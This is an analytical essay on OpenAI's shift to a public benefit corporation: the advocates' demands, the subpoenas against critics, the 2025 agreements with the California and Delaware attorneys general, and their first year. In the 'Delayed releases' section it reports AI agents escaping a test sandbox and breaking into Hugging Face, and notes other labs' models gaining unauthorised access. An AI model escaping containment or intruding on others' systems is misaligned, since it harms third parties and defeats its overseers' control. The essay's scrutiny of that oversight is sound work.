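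In its December post, OpenAI complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". It saw this restriction as a defect that kept away the money it needed. Much of the disagreement stems from the fact that the advocates regarded the same restriction as the main safeguard.

### The letter of 15 May 2025

Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz signed the letter for OpenAI. They were responding to the EyesOnOpenAI petition and did not address the separate letter from Hedley's group, though many of their arguments are relevant to that letter.

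OpenAI mainly argued that the nonprofit would stay in control. The nonprofit alone would appoint the new company's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. The power to remove directors met one of the demands of Hedley's group.

But the lawyers also conceded what worried that group most, that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI had told investors in the existing company that the mission came first. Whitmer told Obsolete that he was glad about the power to dismiss directors but that it was "a far cry" from the nonprofit's existing direct control. Members of his group wrote in Tech Policy Press that the mission would play a much weaker role. OpenAI moved some way towards them in September, when it announced that the company's charter would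 require the mission to guide safety decisions.

In a letter on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers accused the petitioners of attacking a plan that did not exist, since OpenAI was not proposing to end the nonprofit's control. That was correct by then, but the petition had accurately described the December plan, which OpenAI had dropped only ten days earlier.

The lawyers argued that OpenAI had diverted none of the charity's assets. They wrote that these were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the business, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation. They also argued that the petitioners' precedents differed from OpenAI's case, because one concerned telemarketers who had raised charitable donations under false pretences and two others concerned organisations accused of handing charitable assets to their own members. Those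 cases were indeed different, but the lawyers' definition of the assets left out control, which Hedley's group considered the most valuable one. If control counts as an asset, the lawyers' argument works only if the nonprofit really kept it.

The petitioners had also relied on the health insurance conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases involved nonprofits becoming for-profit companies, under statutes written for health care, and that the nonprofit was not converting. The point about the statutes is sound, but the other is weaker. Blue Cross of California had also begun by moving its business into a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled, and the state eventually demanded the full value for charity.

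The lawyers cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, to show that a charity may run a business. The comparison supports OpenAI on that general principle but is less useful on the question of private profit, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its subsidiary outright, while OpenAI has outside investors and employees who hold shares. The lawyers added that Bonta's own office had said questions about tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service.

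OpenAI's lawyers also defended the board. It had eight independent directors, including Zico Kolter, who researches AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and since November 2023 it had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The petitioners had suggested that employees backed Altman that month to protect their shares, and the lawyers said there was "zero support" for this. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman disputed this, telling Obsolete that employees were about to sell shares at the time, that some had millions of dollars at stake, and that Altman loyalists dominated the current board. One anonymous account cannot establish what hundreds of employees were thinking, but it does count against the lawyers' claim that there was no evidence.

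### The alleged links to Musk

OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was acting in his own interest, since he ran a competitor and had bid for the charity's assets. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of setting out to take the company down. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's later court filings showed he had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined it.

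In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers extended the suspicion to other critics. They wrote that powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if OpenAI failed, had "sponsored a false narrative", and that the petitioners' positions echoed those of its competitors. Musk's name appears nearly twenty times in the letter. Around the same time, OpenAI's representatives emailed coalition members to propose a partnership. Orson Aguilar, a coalition leader, forwarded both documents to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was now implying that the coalition worked with Musk.

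There is some documented overlap among OpenAI's opponents. Encode and former OpenAI employees asked to file briefs supporting part of Musk's case. The coalition cited Musk's bid in its petition, and both the coalition and Meta wrote to Bonta. But people with different motives can oppose the same deal, and Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta in January 2024, before Musk had sued OpenAI.

Evidence of money or coordination would matter more, but the lawyers offered none in the letter. They did not identify a payment from Musk to any petitioner, or a lawyer he shared with one. OpenAI later asked nonprofits about their dealings with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risks. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015, but a gift to one organisation a decade earlier does not show that he paid for or directed other groups' campaigns.

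OpenAI also suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a group that opposed the restructuring, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said that the street had once been called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

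The critics denied the charge. Hedley's group said that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one. Encode said that Musk did not fund it and that it had never spoken to him. Outsiders can't fully check these statements, because American nonprofits generally do not have to publish their donors' names. O'Leary's point that the public should know whether an organisation's backers own stakes in OpenAI's rivals is fair. But in October 2025, two months after OpenAI demanded Encode's records, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said only that the company was "still curious to know" whether Encode was working with competitors.

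### The subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used the lawsuit with Musk to serve subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on several nonprofit critics outside the case. The recipients included Encode, CANI, the Midas Project (a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI) and the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped to lead the April petition. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, personally.

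A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home one evening in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston learned of his own subpoena on 19 August, when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents.

Kwon later published the list of documents that OpenAI wanted from Encode. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the subpoenas, reproduced it in full in *OpenAI #15*.

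| Request | Documents OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI in Encode's work on OpenAI | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same parties about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
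| 6 | OpenAI's governance and any change to its structure | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Coordination with Musk on an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | The February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No |

Kwon said that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that a subpoena was a routine way to learn more. He described the Midas Project as a newly formed group that had campaigned for Musk's side. He added that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor to deliver the papers, and that the vendor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

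This explanation fits the requests about Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed everything Encode had on SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating in August. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. They do, but the recipient has to pay a lawyer to negotiate. Johnston also objected because neither he nor his organisation had taken any part in the lawsuit. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but wrote that the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

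Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while SB 53 was before the legislature. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI had also lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom over the bill. It wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. The breadth of the requests supports Calvin's suspicion but does not prove what OpenAI intended.

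Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objection, and Kwon confirmed in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed, so the dispute ended without a ruling on what Encode had to hand over. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge limited OpenAI's wider search for evidence at the end of August, blocking further demands about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it and saying the subject would have to wait. Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct in gathering evidence.

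### What the subpoenas cost small groups

Encode had three full-time employees and the Midas Project had one, while investors valued OpenAI at around $500 billion. Encode handed over nothing but still needed lawyers to deal with the demand. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Field also reported that insurers had refused coverage. Encode kept quiet about the details for weeks because Calvin did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from SB 53.

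A critic can face these burdens without going to court. If the target is already in a lawsuit on the same subject, it can try to obtain the critic's emails through that lawsuit. The Midas Project had stayed out of Musk's case but still received a subpoena. Even an unsuccessful demand can make former employees and other sources afraid to talk. Groups planning such a campaign would do well to find a lawyer and buy insurance before they start. They would also do well to disclose their funding where donors agree, because undisclosed funding was OpenAI's best argument for the subpoenas.

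People connected to OpenAI also criticized its conduct. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that he might be risking his career by objecting, and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

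## Whether the October 2025 agreements were a win

OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding with California on 27 October 2025. A day later, Jennings said in a statement for Delaware that she did not object to the revised restructuring, and OpenAI completed it. The two documents overlap almost entirely. Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions in them and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Public Citizen called the outcome impermissible. Both judgements are defensible because they rest on different ideas of what the public was entitled to.

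### The final terms

The comparison below draws on the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office. Information about the nonprofit's stake and the earlier arrangements comes from Not for Private Gain.

| | Structure before 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the board | The nonprofit's board managed the whole business | The nonprofit would have had a minority shareholder's votes | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors; it can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders |
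| Mission and profit | The mission came first in every decision | Directors would have balanced the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Power to halt releases | The nonprofit had it through full control | The nonprofit would have lost it | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has it |
| State oversight | Attorneys general supervised the nonprofit and, through it, the business | They would have supervised a grant-making nonprofit | They supervise the nonprofit's remaining powers and have meetings, notice and specific terms to enforce |
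| The nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by press reports, and all profits above the caps | Roughly 10% to 20%, by press reports, and nothing above the caps | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares |
| Rights over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None by default | None beyond its powers over safety and the board |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company through a special class of stock, Class N. Whoever holds these shares appoints the company's directors, no matter how many ordinary shares investors own. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to be sold or, with some exceptions, to issue new stock that carries votes for directors.

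Ordinary shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is a weak threat for now because the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares. If it voted to keep a director, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove them. The nonprofit's percentage will fall if OpenAI issues more shares. Its board can also give up the Class N shares.

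The new company's certificate of incorporation contains the term that the advocates valued most. In decisions about safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. If safety staff want three more months to test a new model, a PBC's default rules would let the directors weigh the cost of the delay against the risk, but this term does not. The rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, so the directors could probably consider profits when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law.

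Much therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security". The memorandum does not define the term, but it includes all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee in that category. This seems to give the committee wide discretion over the scope of its own authority. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights or the September 2024 board resolution that set out its authority.

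### The committee's powers

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

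When the agreements took effect, the committee's other three members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom were also directors of the PBC. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said these four people had become extremely powerful on paper but would need "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Tyler Whitmer thought they were quite a good group for the job. He was more worried that four part-time directors would have to do it without staff.

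As a remedy, the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told LAist that the deal set out a "pretty active role" for the committee. He thought it unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight of a company.

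### What the states can do

Senior managers of the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit's board members must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of a PBC.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study it. But he has no veto, so if he objected to a transaction, he would have about three weeks to go to court or persuade OpenAI to change it.

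California's position in court is now clearer than it was during the review, because OpenAI has accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over disputes about the memorandum. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent. But it sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

Some of the terms are weaker than they look. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. The company must publish OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. As Not for Private Gain pointed out, that promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California benefits the state's economy but does little for the mission.

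### The price of the profit caps

The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. In return it received 26% of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years (about 17% a year). OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get.

It has not published the caps either, so nobody outside the company can say whether the exchange was fair. A simplified example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that investors and employees could together have received at most $1 trillion over the company's life, and leave out the warrant and any dilution:

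- If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion. Under the old terms it would have received about $10 billion, assuming that the reported 2% is right.
- If OpenAI pays out about $1.35 trillion, the nonprofit does equally well under either arrangement.
- If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion. Under the old terms it would have received about $4 trillion.

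The new terms are thus better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but worse if it becomes as rich as its founders thought an AGI developer might, which is the case the caps were meant for. The Information reported that the warrant could add hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion, but that would close only part of the gap in this example.

The warrant may also affect safety. Not for Private Gain warned that it gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which could influence the committee's decisions about whether to hold back a model. The nonprofit's ordinary shares already give it some interest in growth, but the warrant adds a deadline for that growth.

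### The loss of AGI

The nonprofit also lost its claim to AGI, which it could have licensed cheaply, handed to a government or kept off the market. Now the PBC can sell AGI like any other product. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which run to 2032, now include AGI, and Microsoft can also develop AGI commercially on its own. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

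Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". Not for Private Gain acknowledged that nonprofit ownership of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, so it would have been a large concession for OpenAI to make. The committee could still block the release of an AGI system it considered unsafe, but it has no obvious power to decide who benefits from a safe one, although that is what the charity's purpose is about.

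### Better or worse than what?

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he thought the result was clearly better than the December 2024 proposal. He found it harder to call the result a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and he called it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

The first of these is hard to dispute, since the final terms are better for the nonprofit in nearly every row of the table. The exception is AGI, where it gained little. But comparing the final terms with the December plan makes the gains look larger, because by mid-May 2025 OpenAI had already promised that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors. Compared with the May plan, the main gains were the mission-only rule, the committee's guaranteed powers, the second independent director, and the states' rights to meetings and notice. These gains still matter, since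 the mission-only rule met much of the demand in the May letter from Hedley's group.

The nonprofit lost a great deal on paper. It used to manage the entire business, and now it appoints directors and controls one category of decisions. It is less certain how much it lost in practice, because its control had achieved little in November 2023. Not for Private Gain suggested that supervision might even become more active, because officials now have regular meetings and specific promises to check. Whitmer also thought that, because of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, shareholders with at least 2% of the stock would now have a better chance of winning a lawsuit if directors put profit ahead of safety.

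Whitmer's third comparison is with the charity that OpenAI's founders promised. The advocates had urged the attorneys general to apply the legal test of whether the restructuring advanced the charitable purpose, and Not for Private Gain concluded that it plainly did not. By that standard, the officials should have rejected the restructuring, and the concessions only reduced the harm.

These advocates were judging the results of their own campaign, so they had some incentive to see progress. But they were specific about what they had lost, and they published tests others could use to check whether the gains were real.

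### The harsher verdicts

On the day of the announcement, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen objected that the restructuring subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit company. Public Citizen had argued before the deal that the business already controlled the nonprofit. If so, the Class N shares mostly confirm the authority of the people who were running it.

This argument had some force because every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC, whose directors the nonprofit had the power to dismiss. Not for Private Gain accepted that if most directors were loyal to the company first, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". That power would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

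The Midas Project wrote that, from the public's point of view, OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", because it had handed so much of the public's share to private investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company. On that estimate, the nonprofit's 26% stake might not have compensated it for giving up full control, let alone for the removal of the profit caps. The nonprofit kept some control, though, so it was owed less than the full value.

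These objections are strongest if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it has predicted. They are less relevant to the risk that the mission-only rule addresses, which is that the company will release a dangerous model next year. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which had cared most about the charity's assets, was dissatisfied enough to ask Bonta in 2026 to revisit the agreement.

### How OpenAI and the officials described it

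OpenAI presented the result as a simplification. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct route to major resources before AGI arrived. Wiblin noted that the company's announcement gave little prominence to the conditions the states had imposed, and that the conditions received little press coverage as a result.

OpenAI also said the nonprofit was positioned to become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. That depends on the warrant, because Microsoft's initial stake, worth about $135 billion, was slightly larger than the nonprofit's.

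The attorneys general described the terms as safeguards. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that safety had priority. The Delaware Department of Justice reported that Jennings had sought nonprofit control, priority for the nonprofit's safety mission and fair financial treatment. Neither official claimed to have preserved the profit caps or the nonprofit's ownership of AGI.

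### The first year

In November 2025 Not for Private Gain named five things to watch:

- whether directors who sat on both boards took their separate duties seriously;
- whether the nonprofit appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise;
- whether it appointed its own chief executive;
- whether it gave the committee staff and money;
- whether OpenAI told the public more.

In September 2026 members of the group reviewed the agreements term by term. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant on five of 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight. It rated three as potentially breached, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and it was too early to judge the other two. The eight presumptions cover matters on which OpenAI had published almost nothing, such as whether the meetings with the states took place and whether the committee's contract was in force.

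#### Staff for the committee

The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they worked on grants and general operations. It had recruited well-qualified people to lead its programmes, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for work on making society more resilient to AI, but it still had no chief executive.

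It is hard to blame the company alone for this, since the nonprofit's board has the final say on what resources it needs. Either the board had not asked for staff or it had not told the public about them. Taylor's 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that the board had not asked. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit does not need its own research laboratory, but his description leaves out the oversight role that the states had made a condition of the deal.

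#### The second independent director

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop a central method of training language models while working at OpenAI. He joined only the nonprofit's board, and also took a seat on the Safety and Security Committee.

California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing member had to leave the company's board. But *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics of the company, concluded that with the appointment OpenAI had met the minimum requirement, though not its intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

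Christiano's expertise makes this the clearest success of the first year. In 2025 Whitmer had wondered whether the new director would be a real safety expert or a shill. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify. But he is one member of a committee whose decisions are mostly secret.

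The same review raised a problem with another member, D'Angelo. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. D'Angelo's stake shows how little the agreements' test of independence excludes when the PBC's board applies it, though it does not prove that he would favour a hasty release.

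#### Delayed releases

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. This is the best evidence that the committee has an effect, but he did not say publicly which models were involved or when. The committee also existed before the agreements, so the delays may not be a result of them. It is not known to have stopped a release altogether.

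A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June and decided they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It did not learn that its models were responsible for the attack until after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

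The committee's power to halt a release did not help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. Its authority also covers how the company develops models, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring if it knew about the earlier signs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee was aware of them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Because of the incident, Not For Private Gain listed the mission-only rule as potentially breached. The question is fair, but the incident is weak evidence of a breach. Poor judgement could have led to the same decisions without anyone considering profit, and models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incident is stronger evidence that the committee lacked the information or staff to supervise testing.

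OpenAI then slowed some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. It released the model within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, but OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the incidents. The framework dated from April 2025 and in September 2026 still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

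#### Reports and enforcement

OpenAI had not published a report on its mission by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in that report what counts as a safety decision, when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and what it had known before the Hugging Face attack. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee quietly prevents dangerous releases or approves nearly everything.

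*OpenAI Report Card* was harsher, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and counting four safety teams that the company had dissolved over about two years. Some of those closures came before the agreements. The accusation about the mission also needs qualification, because the legally binding mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no announced change to the mission since the restructuring.

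Neither attorney general is known to have sued over a breach of the agreements. California sued both the nonprofit and the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but its claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The agreements may face a harder test when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. New investors may want a board that answers to them. If OpenAI tried to weaken the Class N shares to satisfy them, the change would need approval from the nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board. California would then have 21 days to respond.

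## Whether outside pressure changed the attorneys general's decisions

The October 2025 terms count as a success for the advocates only if Bonta and Jennings would have settled for less without pressure from them. Several terms match what outside groups had asked for. But both officials were looking into OpenAI months before most of those groups wrote, and OpenAI had other reasons to make concessions.

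### The order of events

In its September 2025 submission, Public Citizen listed the dates of its earlier letters. The officials and OpenAI gave dates for most of their own steps.

| Date | Officials and OpenAI | Outside groups and companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | | Public Citizen asks Bonta to investigate OpenAI |
| 5 March 2024 | | Public Citizen writes again |
| About April 2024 | California begins its investigation, by Bonta's later account | |
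| 6 June 2024 | | Public Citizen writes a third time |
| 30 September 2024 | | Public Citizen writes about OpenAI's apparent plan to convert |
| 9 October 2024 | Jennings opens Delaware's review | |
| December 2024 | California questions OpenAI about its assets; OpenAI publishes its plan | Meta writes to Bonta; Public Citizen writes to both officials |
| Around New Year 2025 | Delaware tells the federal court about its review | |
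| 9 April 2025 | | EyesOnOpenAI petitions Bonta |
| 17 April 2025 | | Hedley's group writes to both officials |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control | |
| 12 May 2025 | | Hedley's group asks for stronger terms |
| 15 May 2025 | OpenAI's lawyers describe the new plan to Bonta | |
| 5 September 2025 | Both officials write to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT | |
| 11 September 2025 | OpenAI announces a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit | |
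| 12 September 2025 | | Public Citizen asks both officials to reject the plan |
| 10 and 13 October 2025 | OpenAI gives California notice of the transaction | |
| 27 and 28 October 2025 | California and Delaware agree not to object | |

### Who started the reviews

Both reviews began before Hedley's group sent its letter in April 2025. On 28 October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office said it had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start around April 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice said that Jennings had acted "in reaction to news" of OpenAI's plan. Public Citizen's first listed letter to her came ten weeks later.

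Public Citizen may have had more influence on the start of California's inquiry. It sent its January letter to the attorney general's general inquiry unit (Public Citizen, 2024). Eight weeks later, Weissman addressed the next letter to Bonta and a deputy attorney general, Lamerdin, so someone on the staff had probably taken up the matter by then. According to the Santa Barbara Independent, Lamerdin wrote the December letter questioning OpenAI.

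Bonta's office said its investigation concerned the restructuring, but OpenAI had announced no such plan by April 2024. Either "a year and a half" was a rough figure or the office first looked into OpenAI for another reason, possibly Public Citizen's letters or Musk's first lawsuit, which he filed a few days before the March letter.

The officials' early start shows that they were paying attention, but not what terms they would have accepted without outside pressure. California's regulator had also reviewed the Blue Cross plan, and the terms improved only after outsiders objected.

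Bonta and Jennings had their own reason to object to the December 2024 proposal, which would have ended most of their authority over OpenAI's business. Rob Wiblin made this point in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, an interview recorded the day after OpenAI's retreat. The two officials would therefore very likely have reviewed the plan even if no one had sent letters, and probably resisted part of it. It is much less certain that they would have asked for a duty to put the mission first.

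### OpenAI's retreat in May 2025

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control 18 days after Hedley's group wrote to the attorneys general, and 12 days after the letter became public. The company said it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the attorneys general's offices. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and its announcement did not mention outside groups.

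Both accounts serve the interests of those who gave them. Officials benefit from claiming a result as their own, and a company that has just backed down may prefer to say that it listened to the community. "Civic leaders" is also vague. It could mean the foundations behind the EyesOnOpenAI petition or the advisers on OpenAI's own nonprofit commission, though it would be an unusual term for former employees and law professors.

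Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, told 80,000 Hours that the letters had made the officials realise how many constituencies were worried. But the speed of the change surprised her, and she did not know what had finally caused it. She and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also considered explanations that had little to do with the officials. The nonprofit's directors might have examined the plan closely for the first time, perhaps because so many people were criticising it, or investors might have wanted certainty.

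The speed is weaker evidence of the letter's influence than it seems. Eighteen days is a short time to rethink who controls a company worth $300 billion, so OpenAI had probably started before the letter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), OpenAI said in October that it had been in dialogue with the two offices for nearly a year, so the talks began months before April.

OpenAI had also been considering a similar arrangement for a different reason. In its May follow-up, Not for Private Gain (2025) cited a February Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover by Musk, who had just bid for the charity's assets. The Class N shares, through which the nonprofit now appoints the company's directors, are a version of that idea. OpenAI did not need the advocates to suggest it, though the April letter may have hastened the decision.

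### Demands and results

If the advocates shaped the agreements, their demands should reappear in the final terms. The comparison below checks those demands against the memorandum signed by the California Department of Justice (2025) and the company's certificate of incorporation. "Refused" means the final terms omit a demand, whether or not an official considered it.

| Demand | Made by | Result | Final terms |
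|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders put the mission ahead of profit | Hedley's group | Partly granted | They must do so in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest can enforce that duty | Hedley's group | Partly granted | The agreements give new rights only to the attorneys general |
| The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors | Hedley's group | Granted | It can, and so can two-thirds of shareholders |
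| The nonprofit can dismiss the company's executives | Hedley's group | Refused | The agreements give it no such power |
| Nobody can amend the nonprofit's powers away | Hedley's group | Granted | Changes that weaken its special shares need its written approval |
| The nonprofit's directors get staff, money and information | Hedley's group | Partly granted | The company must share information and reasonable resources, but the agreements set no budget |
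| Most of the nonprofit's directors have no interest in the business | Hedley's group | Partly granted | The independence rule covers the company's board, which judges its own members |
| The attorneys general oversee the changes | Hedley's group | Granted | They have regular meetings and advance notice |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safer project | Hedley's group | Partly granted | The company must publish the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate |
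| Investors' profits stay capped | Hedley's group | Refused | The nonprofit gets shares and a warrant instead |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Hedley's group | Refused | The company can sell it |
| Directors who undermined the restructuring decision leave | Hedley's group | Refused | The agreements remove nobody |
| OpenAI's nonprofit dissolves | Public Citizen | Refused | It survives |
| The assets go to independent charities | Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI | Refused | OpenAI's own nonprofit holds the shares |

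Hedley's group got all or part of eight of its twelve demands, while the other groups' two main demands failed. The officials mostly granted requests that preserved their own authority or the nonprofit's formal powers. They refused those that would have cost investors a great deal of money or forced directors out. The letters may have persuaded the two officials, but they could have made the same decisions because they wanted to keep their authority and avoid a long lawsuit.

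A match between an advocate's demand and a term of the restructuring is weak evidence that the demand influenced the attorneys general, because the advocates and the officials worked from the same material. Hedley's group took most of its list of demands from safeguards that OpenAI already had and that Altman had described to the Senate. Any lawyer reviewing the restructuring for the state would have started with the same documents.

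An outcome can match a group's request without having resulted from it. Hedley's group asked on 12 May that the nonprofit have the power to dismiss directors, and three days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that it would. A long legal letter takes time to prepare, so OpenAI had probably settled the point before the request arrived.

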